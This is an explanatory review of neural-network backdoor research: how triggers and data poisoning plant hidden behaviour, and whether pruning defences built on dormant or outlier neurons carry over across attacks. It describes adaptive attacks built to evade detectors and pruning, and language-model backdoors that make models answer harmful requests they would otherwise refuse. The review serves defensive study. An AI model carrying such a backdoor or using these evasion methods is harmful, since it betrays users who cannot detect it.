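# Do the statistical patterns found in backdoored neural networks generalise across attacks?

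## Backdoors, triggers and what it means for a pattern to generalise

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works about as well as one without a backdoor on ordinary inputs, but it does what the attacker wants when the input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker chose. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a slight warp of an image or a phrase.

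In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a detector for US traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square on them as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

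A user who tests a backdoored network on ordinary images will find nothing wrong. Many defences therefore look inside the network for a statistical pattern that researchers have seen in backdoored models, such as neurons that stay inactive until the trigger appears. They then remove the parts that show the pattern, or flag the model. However, researchers usually find these patterns by studying a handful of attacks, and a defence that looks for one pattern will miss an attack that produces a different one. The defence's usefulness therefore depends on how widely its pattern holds across attacks.

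### How a backdoor gets in, and what the defender has

The easiest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels to a target class and returns them to the dataset. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Narcissus* that the network learns the trigger easily because training pushes it to fit every label, and nothing else in those images points to the target class. Very few images can be enough. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added around 50 to a face-recognition set of about 600,000, and their trigger then worked more than 90% of the time. Their attack assumed no knowledge of the network's architecture or the rest of the data.

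Training is expensive, so users often hand it to a cloud service or download a finished model. An attacker who runs the training can alter the schedule and the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) as well as the data.

An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly. Gu and colleagues already allowed for an attacker who sets them by hand. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, describe a later attack, DFBA, that builds its backdoor from one neuron in every layer except the output. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) applies direct editing of a finished model's weights to AI agents.

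The defender usually has the network, including all its weights, and a small set of clean samples. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gave each rival defence in its tests 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set, from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The defender doesn't have the trigger, and often doesn't know whether there is one. A defender who trained the network on somebody else's data can at least search that data for poison, but one who downloaded a finished model cannot.

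### Neurons, channels and scores

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The result is its activation. For a whole layer $i$,

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the constants, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. The usual choice for $\phi$, called ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron whose output is above zero is active, and one whose output is zero is dormant.

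Most of the image networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the image and records the response at each position. The resulting grid of responses is called a channel. Strictly speaking, a channel contains many neurons, but they all share the same filter, so papers on pruning tend to treat the whole channel as one unit and call it a neuron. Pruning means removing these units, and *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) defines pruning a neuron as reducing the number of a layer's output channels by one.

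Two scores describe how an attack or a defence is doing. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For an attack with a single target class, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only test images from the other classes:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of images with } y \neq t \text{ and } f(T(x)) = t}{\text{number of images with } y \neq t}.$$

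Here $f$ is the network, $T$ adds the trigger to image $x$, $y$ is the true label and $t$ is the target class. The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class. Without it, roughly a tenth of an attack's successes on a ten-class problem would not depend on the trigger.

An all-to-one attack sends every triggered input to one class. An all-to-all attack sends triggered inputs from each class to a different class, typically the next in the list, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered.

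A good defence brings the attack success rate close to zero with little loss of clean accuracy, but the defender can measure only clean accuracy. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg note that their defender cannot tell when pruning has disabled the backdoor. The defender therefore prunes until accuracy on clean data has dropped by a set amount, and hopes that the backdoor has been disabled by then.

### The attacks that recur

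Eight attacks on image classifiers often appear in tests of defences. Some are dirty-label attacks, where the attacker gives poisoned images a false label. Others are clean-label attacks, where every poisoned image still looks correctly labelled to a human.

- BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, stamps a fixed patch on the image and changes the label.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a whole picture (often Hello Kitty) faintly into the image.
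- Turner and colleagues' attack is the usual "clean-label" entry in tables of results. It poisons only images from the target class. Simply adding a trigger to those fails, because the network can recognise the object and has no need of the trigger. Even with a quarter of the images poisoned, only one class passed 50% success. So the attack first distorts each image slightly, which makes the object harder to classify and the trigger more useful.
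- Refool, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, adds reflections like those in a window pane and leaves the labels alone.
- The input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to draw a different trigger for every image. A trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- WaNet bends the image very slightly. When Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, asked people to tell altered images from originals, they got 28% wrong. For the four older attacks in the same test the figure was below 8%.
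- Narcissus, from Zeng and colleagues, is clean-label and computes its trigger so that, to a model, it resembles the target class itself. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, poisoning 0.05% of the data gave an attack success rate of 85.81%.
- Adap-Blend, by Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, starts from the Blended trigger. It uses weakened fragments of the trigger during training, leaves some triggered images with their correct labels, and saves the full trigger for the attack itself.

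Whether an attack uses false labels affects defences as well as human inspection. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that a false label creates a mismatch with the image that label audits or clustering can expose. Clean-label attacks avoid this mismatch and may also change where in the network the backdoor ends up, which would directly affect pruning.

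### Trigger-activated change

Anyone who has the trigger can measure which channels respond to it. Zheng and colleagues run each test image through the network twice, once clean and once with the trigger, and record how far each channel's output moves. They call the average the trigger-activated change, or TAC. For channel $k$ of layer $l$ it is

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \right\|_2,$$

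where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of test images, $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's output on image $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger. The double bars take the difference at every position in the channel's grid, square it, add up the squares and take the root. A channel that the trigger silences can therefore score as high as one that it excites. Bigger grids also tend to give bigger totals, so it is safer to compare TAC within a layer than between layers.

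TAC measures how strongly a channel responds to the trigger, but a channel might respond strongly while later layers make no use of its output. A backdoor neuron is one whose removal substantially lowers the attack success rate, so confirming that a neuron qualifies requires removing it and measuring that rate again.

A larger problem is that defenders can't compute TAC, because the formula needs the trigger. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) call it an "oracle metric" for this reason in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*. Defenders must instead use a pruning criterion, a score they can compute from the weights or from clean data, and hope it picks out the same channels.

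Whether the network contains a small set of trigger-sensitive neurons is a separate question from whether a criterion computed without the trigger can find that set, and papers do not always distinguish the two.

Consider a layer with only four channels, and two invented attacks on it.

| TAC | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
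| Attack B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The trigger changes the layer's activations by a similar total amount in both attacks. In attack A, channel 4 accounts for 87% of that total. Pruning it may be enough to remove the backdoor, but this is not certain because TAC values do not add up to an attack success rate. In attack B, the largest channel accounts for 29%. Pruning the top three still leaves a total of 0.9, compared with 0.6 after pruning one channel in attack A, and removes most of the layer's capacity to process ordinary inputs. Even a defender who knew the trigger would therefore have no good choice of channels to prune.

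In attack A, a defender who doesn't have the trigger might prune the channels that are least active on clean images. If channel 4 only detects the trigger, it is pruned first and the defence works. If channel 4 also helps to recognise aeroplanes, it may well be pruned last, after three harmless channels. The small set of channels exists in both cases, but in the second, low activity on clean images doesn't identify it.

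Xu and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether such a set exists. They tested ten published attacks, using the real trigger to rank channels by TAC and pruning them in that order. For every attack, they found a cut-off at which the attack success rate was low and clean accuracy was still high, so these attacks resemble attack A. They then built an attack, Grond, that is more like attack B. During training, Grond repeatedly finds the channels most sensitive to input changes and resets their weights to the layer's average, which spreads the backdoor across many channels. Pruning Grond's high-TAC channels lowers clean accuracy, so although concentration is evidently common, an attacker can avoid it.

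The evidence that a criterion can find the set is less encouraging. Zheng and colleagues found that a score based on the weights alone tracks TAC closely, but their plot covers only one BadNets model. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues report that existing criteria, including that one, often agree poorly with TAC. They propose a replacement, which gives them some reason to stress the point. Still, poor agreement would explain how pruning by TAC can work on attacks that defeat the pruning methods used in practice.

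A failed defence does not always show which of the two questions had the unfavourable answer. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) describes a clean-label attack on spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses. Pruning the quietest neurons left attack success unchanged in three of the tested combinations of dataset and network. In the others it fell by at most 28 percentage points, with an uncertainty nearly as large. The paper's explanation is that a clean-label trigger has to use neurons that ordinary inputs already use, so no dormant backdoor neuron forms. That seems plausible, and Zeng and colleagues say something similar of Narcissus, where removing the trigger's features hurts accuracy first. But the result is equally consistent with a backdoor spread over many neurons and one confined to a few busy ones. Telling them apart would take a measurement like TAC.

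### Four tests of generalisation

A pattern helps a defender only if it appears in backdoored networks and not in clean ones. When Xu and colleagues tested a detector called Unicorn, it tended to report every class as a backdoor target, even in models trained without poisoned data.

Suppose, then, that a pattern does separate backdoored from clean networks for one attack, on one dataset. Four tests show how far it extends.

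1. Other training settings of the same attack. The attacker can change the poisoning rate, the choice of target or the details of training and keep the trigger as it was. Poisoning rates alone vary enormously: Zheng and colleagues used 10% by default, Xu and colleagues 5%, and Narcissus can work at 0.05%. WaNet shows how much the details of training can matter. After ordinary poisoned training, Nguyen and Tran found, their networks had learned pixel-level traces of the warping and not the warp itself. That exposed them to Neural Cleanse, a detector that looks for a class into which an abnormally small patch can push any image. Nguyen and Tran then added training images with random warps and correct labels. The type of trigger was the same as before, and the detector no longer caught it.

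2. Other attack types. Here the trigger or the method of planting it changes. The input-aware attack is a clean case: when every image needs its own trigger, there is no small patch that works on all of them, and Neural Cleanse finds nothing odd.

3. Other datasets, architectures and kinds of data. Gu and colleagues ran into this limit in the first paper on the subject. Their backdoored digit classifier had filters in its first layer that served only to detect the trigger. They looked for the same thing in their traffic-sign networks and did not find it, though some neurons in the last convolutional layer did respond only to the trigger. They suspected that signs appear at many sizes and angles, so that the network has to assemble its trigger detector over several layers.

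4. Attackers who know the criterion. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it will face is an adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues began from a regularity that held across many published attacks, namely that poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters inside the network. They asked whether it was unavoidable, and designed Adap-Blend to show that it was not.

The third test extends TAC from image models to language models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average direction in which a trigger shifts a layer's activations. Every backdoor tested was meant to make the model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The directions were compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for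 two triggers of the same type, such as two random-looking words or two literary styles, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types. The pattern therefore holds when the trigger changes. It may not hold when the purpose changes, because backdoors with the same purpose produce similar text, and Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that similar outputs may account for some of the similarity in activations.

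The tests overlap. For example, Nguyen and Tran added random warps to WaNet's training because a detector had caught the earlier version, so WaNet belongs partly under adaptive attacks.

The tests also matter more to some users than to others. A defence that fails only against attackers who know its criterion still stops those who haven't considered it, and some adaptive attacks require a lot of access. Grond requires control of the whole training process, while Adap-Blend only requires the attacker to alter a small part of the training data.

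## Neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues found the oldest pattern of this kind in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign detector. They compared the layer's average activations on clean images with those on images containing the trigger, and found that some neurons responded only to the trigger. These neurons formed three distinct groups, and the trigger had no effect on the rest of the layer.

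There is some evidence that these neurons helped cause the backdoor behaviour and didn't just fire alongside it. Gu and colleagues adapted the backdoored US sign detector to Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded it might, by keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the layers after them. The same neurons still fired at the trigger, and accuracy was 61.6% with the trigger against 74.9% without it. In a Swedish network built from a clean detector, the gap was only 2.5 points. When they multiplied the input weights of these neurons in the backdoored network by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The drop on clean signs may mean that some of these neurons were only nearly silent on clean inputs, although larger weights can also activate a neuron that was silent before.

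### Pruning the quietest neurons first

Liu and colleagues argued from this finding that a network that learns a hidden task without getting worse at its main one must have spare neurons, which the backdoor uses. If so, a defender could find the backdoor neurons without having the trigger, because they would be among the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. They found the same separation in a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network.

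Their pruning defence gives each neuron a score, its average activation on clean data:

$$s_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} a_k(x),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the defender's set of clean inputs and $a_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ on input $x$. The defender removes neurons one at a time, lowest score first, and measures clean accuracy after each. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because later layers represent features with fewer active neurons and removing one there has more effect. The procedure requires no training, so it is cheap.

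Pruning goes through roughly three phases. The first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which affects neither accuracy nor attack success. The second removes neurons that only the trigger activates, so attack success falls while clean accuracy holds. The third removes neurons necessary for classifying clean inputs, so clean accuracy drops and the defender stops.

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three attacks. The face network identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one target person. A noise pattern makes the speech network classify each spoken digit as the next one, so this is an all-to-all attack. A Post-it note makes the traffic-sign detector choose either of the two wrong classes. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points and cut attack success from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic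 signs. The traffic-sign attack's success rate is harder to reduce because any wrong answer counts as a success.

Attack success held up until pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer, and then fell sharply. The backdoor neurons therefore had low activity on clean inputs, but most of the layer had even lower activity. The defence worked because these networks could lose most of the layer without losing much accuracy. Other architectures may tolerate less pruning. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) describes an attack on vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches). There, pruning reached a similar limit on accuracy loss after removing 3.49% of the hidden neurons across the network, and the backdoor's neurons were not dormant on clean inputs.

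### Why fine-tuning joined the defence

Liu and colleagues also found that clean and triggered inputs don't have to use different neurons. They produced backdoored versions of all three networks in which both kinds of input used the same neurons, with clean accuracy within 3 points of the earlier versions. Pruning failed on these new versions. On faces, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time attack success came down. On speech, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55 points, compared with 4 points previously. Ordinary poisoned training thus often produces dormancy, but a backdoor can work without it. Liu and colleagues note that a trigger might suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or that the backdoor might depend on how strongly a neuron fires.

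This is why they added fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning can change neurons that clean inputs activate, including shared ones, but it has almost no hold on dormant neurons. To see why, write $z_k = w_k a_{i-1} + b_k$ for the input to neuron $k$ before the non-linear function. Training changes the neuron's weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss $L$,

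$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}\,\phi'(z_k)\,a_{i-1}.$$

ReLU is flat below zero, so $\phi'(z_k)$ is zero whenever the neuron is dormant. If no clean input activates the neuron, its gradient is zero on all the clean data, and fine-tuning on that data leaves its weights as the attacker set them. Pruning, however, removes such neurons. Fine-pruning first prunes the dormant neurons and then fine-tunes what remains.

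The table gives attack success rates after each defence, in per cent. "Separate" means the original attacks and "shared" means the versions in which clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons.

| Network | Separate: fine-tuning alone | Separate: fine-pruning | Shared: fine-tuning alone | Shared: fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech | 43.5 | 2.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
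| Traffic signs | 92.1 | 28.8 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and on traffic signs accuracy rose. In the original speech and traffic-sign attacks, fine-tuning alone left much of the backdoor in place, as expected from the gradient argument. In the face network, however, fine-tuning alone reduced attack success from 100% to 0%, which is hard to explain if the backdoor neurons were completely dormant on clean faces. They may have been only nearly dormant, or the later layers may have changed enough that these neurons no longer affected the output.

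Wang, Yao and colleagues give the gradient argument some independent support in *Neural Cleanse*. They fine-tuned four networks with BadNets backdoors on clean images only, for one pass through the data, and attack success stayed above 93% in all four. However, they suggest a different explanation, that BadNets training changes every layer, which makes the backdoor harder to undo.

Fine-pruning is a better defence than pruning alone, but a worse test of whether backdoor neurons are dormant, because the fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor by itself. A cleaner test is to run only the pruning stage. *Temporal Poisoning* did this for its spiking networks, ranking neurons by their firing rate on 2,000 clean samples and stopping after accuracy fell by 4 points. *Lazare, veni foras* points out that neurons with little effect on a model's ordinary predictions are candidates for pruning, but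 that this does not show that a given pruning rule removes the backdoor.

### The same trigger in differently trained networks

Garg, who had worked on both *BadNets* and *Fine-Pruning*, later helped to show that the pattern was fragile. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) point out that the pattern was first seen in networks trained with a single set of hyper-parameters (training settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the choice of optimiser). When they retrained the sunglasses backdoor with different hyper-parameters, clean faces also activated the backdoor neurons, and fine-pruning lowered attack success only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Fine-pruning had reduced attack success to zero in Liu and colleagues' test, which used the same trigger.

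They also fine-pruned eight other backdoored networks. Of all nine, only the clean-label one fell below 20%, to 14.68%. The figure was still 57.35% for an all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, 45.5% for a photo filter used as a trigger, and 99.69% for a Post-it note on traffic signs.

Two of the nine were face networks that each responded to three triggers (lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses). In the network where all three triggers led to the same person, the sunglasses still worked 94.94% of the time after fine-pruning. In the network where each trigger led to a different person, the sunglasses stopped working, although the other two triggers survived. Counting the original test, fine-pruning eliminated the sunglasses trigger in two face networks and barely weakened it in two others, so a defender could not have predicted the outcome from the trigger alone.

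Veldanda and Garg searched for settings that made their attacks effective, so their results show that the pattern can fail but are weak evidence of how often it does. It can also fail without a clever attacker. An attacker who runs the training can try several settings and keep the network whose backdoor survives pruning. An attacker who only poisons the data can't choose the settings, but the victim may happen to choose ones that protect the backdoor.

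In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues had earlier applied fine-pruning to their own network for German traffic signs and found that its accuracy dropped quickly. They then ranked neurons using the approximate trigger that their detector reconstructs. They added this trigger to clean images, measured how much each neuron's activation changed, and pruned the neurons that changed most. In the last convolutional layer, removing at most 8% of the neurons brought attack success below 1% on all four of their BadNets networks, including the one for traffic signs, and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

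So the traffic-sign network did contain a small set of neurons that the backdoor depended on. Fine-pruning had damaged the network's accuracy, which suggests that low activity on clean images was a poor way to find them. The choice of layer also mattered. When Wang and colleagues pruned the second-to-last layer of a face network, which had only 160 neurons, clean accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time the attack's success rate was down to 1.6%. They describe the clean and backdoor neurons in that layer as "heavily mixed".

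### Pruning the loudest neurons instead

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, a different group from the one that built Grond, proposed nearly the opposite rule. They trained one backdoored network, an AlexNet for German traffic signs with a small square as the trigger, and compared three summaries of the activations in its last convolutional layer. Two of them, the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms, add up activity over the whole layer. The third, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, is simply the largest value:

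$$\lVert a \rVert_\infty = \max_j |a_j|.$$

Adding the trigger raised the highest values of all three, but it had the greatest effect on the largest activation. They concluded that a defender should prune neurons with high peak activations. The defender first sets the threshold at the highest activation that clean images produce, about 32 in their network, then lowers it as long as clean accuracy does not drop.

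The rule had modest results even on the network it was based on. A threshold of 7 lowered attack success from 81.61% to 48.42% and clean accuracy by 1.7 points. A threshold of 6 lowered attack success to 42.99%, but clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points. These thresholds are far below the peak activation on clean images, so the rule presumably removes some neurons that clean images activate strongly.

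The observations behind the two rules are compatible, because a neuron can be silent on every clean image and very active when the trigger appears, as the neurons in *BadNets* were. But when a defender has only clean images, one rule means first removing the neurons that respond least to them, and the other means first removing those that respond most.

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, ran both rules against the same attacks. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, and gave the defender 500 clean images. These are the attack success rates they measured, in per cent.

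| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning | Peak-activation pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 100.00 | 2.16 | 2.97 | 100.00 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89 | 60.76 | 66.82 | 6.67 |
| Clean-label | 98.83 | 95.73 | 99.36 | 98.76 |
| WaNet | 99.67 | 9.37 | 1.03 | 99.74 |
| Blended | 99.62 | 90.27 | 90.92 | 99.77 |
| Refool | 98.40 | 17.78 | 75.98 | 98.47 |
| Input-aware | 97.91 | 9.52 | 16.13 | 88.48 |

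The two BadNets rows use the same kind of trigger and differ only in how classes map to targets, but the pruning methods affect them differently. Fine-pruning nearly eliminates the all-to-one attack and leaves two-thirds of the all-to-all attack, while peak-activation pruning does nothing to the all-to-one attack and nearly eliminates the all-to-all attack.

The two attacks may use different neurons. In an all-to-one attack, the network can ignore the rest of the image once it detects the trigger, so a detector that is silent on clean images is enough. In an all-to-all attack, the network still has to recognise the object, because a triggered cat and a triggered ship go to different classes. The trigger must therefore work together with neurons that clean images also activate. If so, pruning neurons with low activations would remove the all-to-one backdoor, and pruning those with high activations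 would remove the all-to-all backdoor.

The results for fine-tuning alone undermine half of this. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 2.16% and 60.76%, slightly better than the 2.97% and 66.82% left by fine-pruning. Pruning added no benefit visible in the table, so the gap between the two fine-pruning results probably reflects how easily fine-tuning overwrites each backdoor, and isn't evidence that one set of neurons was dormant and the other wasn't. Across the whole table, pruning clearly helped only against WaNet. Against Refool, fine-pruning did much worse than fine-tuning alone, and against Blended it lowered clean accuracy by 23 points and still left attack success above 90%.

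Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, come closer to testing dormancy by itself. They say their version of fine-pruning leaves the network's parameters unaltered, which implies pruning without fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, also with 500 clean images, the all-to-one BadNets attack still had an average success rate of 86.49% after this defence. Dormancy therefore seems to have failed on the type of attack that first suggested it. They attribute this to some channels responding strongly to both clean images and triggers, and they plot each channel's peak activation to show it. The same defence reduced the success rate of WaNet to 0.37% and of the input-aware attack to 4.09%, although both attacks were designed to evade defences.

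The other half of the reversal is harder to dismiss, because peak-activation pruning as published involves no fine-tuning. It cut the all-to-all attack's success rate from 93.89% to 6.67% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. The backdoor in that network seems to have depended on strongly active neurons that ordinary classification could do without. But this was the rule's only success in seven attacks, and Zheng and colleagues give one figure per attack with no measure of spread. The spread can be large, as Wang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 17 points for fine-pruning on BadNets. The first tests of pruning also provide a counterexample, because removing the quietest neurons cut the success rate of the all-to-all speech attack from 77% to 13%, which should not have happened if all-to-all backdoors always relied on strongly active neurons.

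Clean-label attacks give equally inconsistent results. After fine-pruning, attack success was 14.68% in Veldanda and Garg's test, 13.81% in Wang and colleagues' and 99.36% in Zheng and colleagues'. Clean accuracy in Veldanda and Garg's test rose from 89% to 99%, so fine-tuning must have changed the network considerably, and the low attack success is weak evidence about dormant neurons. The three tests also used different datasets, triggers and networks, and any of these could have affected the results.

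Changing the dataset alone can make fine-pruning fail. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their tests on Tiny-ImageNet, the all-to-one BadNets attack still succeeded 99.48% of the time after fine-pruning, compared with 2.97% on CIFAR-10. WaNet's success rate rose from 1.03% to 100%. Fine-pruning against BadNets also reduced clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 61.36% to 35.41%. Peak-activation pruning left the BadNets attack at 90.39%. They could not repeat the all-to-all attack because it did not work with 200 classes, so these tests don't show whether the reversal would have held on Tiny-ImageNet.

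The observation about high activations has been more successful in a defence that doesn't prune. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) caps each neuron's activation at a level chosen to preserve accuracy on clean images. A neuron that serves both clean inputs and the backdoor can then keep working on clean inputs and lose only its extreme values. In the 2023 comparison, this method used 50 clean images and brought the success rates of five of six attacks below 10%, including BadNets at 1.49%. The exception was a very faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image, which still worked 81.77% of the time. This pattern raises activations only slightly above the levels that clean images produce, so the caps remove little.

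## Neurons with unusual activation distributions

The fine-pruning and peak-activation results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet are baselines from *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, in which Zheng and colleagues propose two pruning methods of their own. They look for neurons whose values on triggered inputs differ clearly from their values on clean inputs, wherever those values lie. This pattern, which they call "attack-invariant", is broader than dormancy. It includes dormant neurons that fire at the trigger, as well as active neurons that the trigger pushes higher or suppresses.

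### Two humps instead of one

They measured the pre-activation, a neuron's value before the non-linear function, because ReLU would hide any difference below zero. They kept only the largest value from each channel's grid. Over many clean images, a single neuron's values usually form a roughly Gaussian distribution.

They then passed 1,000 images through a backdoored ResNet-18, with and without the trigger. The trigger hardly changed the distribution of activations in an ordinary neuron. In a backdoor neuron, the activations for triggered images formed a second peak some distance from the first.

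Two assumptions turn this observation into a method. The first is that backdoor neurons exist. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$ of a network $F$, Zheng and colleagues define its sensitivity to the backdoor as

$$\alpha(F,l,k) = L_{bd}(F) - L_{bd}(F_{-(l,k)}),$$

where $F_{-(l,k)}$ is the network without that neuron and $L_{bd}$ is the loss on triggered images, measured against their true labels. This loss is high while the backdoor works, so a neuron is sensitive if pruning it moves triggered images back towards their true classes. The assumption is that at least one neuron has a sensitivity above some threshold. Because the definition removes one neuron at a time, a backdoor with enough redundancy could violate it even if pruning a larger group would work.

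The second assumption describes the shape of the distributions. If a share $\rho$ of the training data is poisoned, each neuron's pre-activation $\phi_k^{(l)}$ follows a mixture of two Gaussians,

$$\phi_k^{(l)} \sim (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the neuron's mean and variance on clean images, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the same quantities on triggered ones. In backdoor neurons the two means are far apart. In all other neurons the means almost coincide, and so do the variances.

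They say the second assumption comes from observation and that their methods work only when it holds. Everything they derive follows from it, so the strength of the invariance claim depends on how wide a range of attacks they tried.

### Scoring neurons with the poisoned data

Entropy-based pruning (EP) is for a defender who still has the poisoned training data but can't tell which images are poisoned. It passes all the data through the network and computes each neuron's differential entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a continuous quantity $Z$ with density $p$ is:

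$$h(Z) = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz.$$

The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. EP therefore subtracts each neuron's mean, divides by its standard deviation and computes the entropy of the result. An ordinary neuron should have an entropy near the Gaussian maximum, $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e)\approx 1.42$, and one whose activations form two humps should have a lower entropy. The division is essential because, without it, two humps have more entropy than one, since a value could belong to either. A distant second hump also increases the standard deviation, and dividing by this larger number takes the entropy below the Gaussian's.

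Clean images can also produce two humps. A channel in a late layer that detects aeroplanes may give high values on aeroplanes and low values on everything else. Aeroplanes make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, the same share as poisoned images in most of these tests, so EP cannot distinguish this channel from one that responds to poison.

### Scoring neurons without it

A defender who downloaded a finished model doesn't have the poisoned data, but the network may hold a trace of it. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. During training it computes these from the current batch of images, and it also stores running averages to use once training is over. If the batches contained poison, the stored averages describe the whole mixture:

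$$\tilde\mu = (1-\rho)\mu + \rho\hat\mu,$$

$$\tilde\sigma^2 = (1-\rho)\sigma^2 + \rho\hat\sigma^2 + \rho(1-\rho)(\hat\mu-\mu)^2.$$

The last term grows with the distance between the humps. It is close to zero for an ordinary neuron, and the neuron's stored statistics match the clean ones.

Batch-norm pruning (BNP) checks for this mismatch. The defender passes a few clean images through the network to estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$, treats both distributions as Gaussian, and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. This measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical:

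$$D_{KL} = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12.$$

BNP would not flag the aeroplane channel, because aeroplanes contribute equally to the stored statistics and the clean ones. It was also much faster than the alternatives in Zheng and colleagues' tests on 500 images, taking 0.39 seconds compared with 10.69 for EP and 12.35 for fine-tuning.

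BNP has two weaknesses. First, the stored statistics cover every position in a channel's grid, whereas the mixture assumption concerns only the largest value. A small patch may affect only a few positions in an early layer, changing the maximum a lot but the stored average very little. Second, any difference between the defender's images and the training images will produce a mismatch. When Zheng and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with distorted images, BNP still removed a BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy fell from 93.60% to as low as 90.99%, presumably because BNP pruned some harmless channels.

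### Where to draw the line

Both methods prune outliers within each layer. If $\bar h$ and $s_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropies in a layer, and $\bar K$ and $s_K$ those of the divergences, the thresholds are

$$\tau_h = \bar h - u\,s_h, \qquad \tau_K = \bar K + u\,s_K.$$

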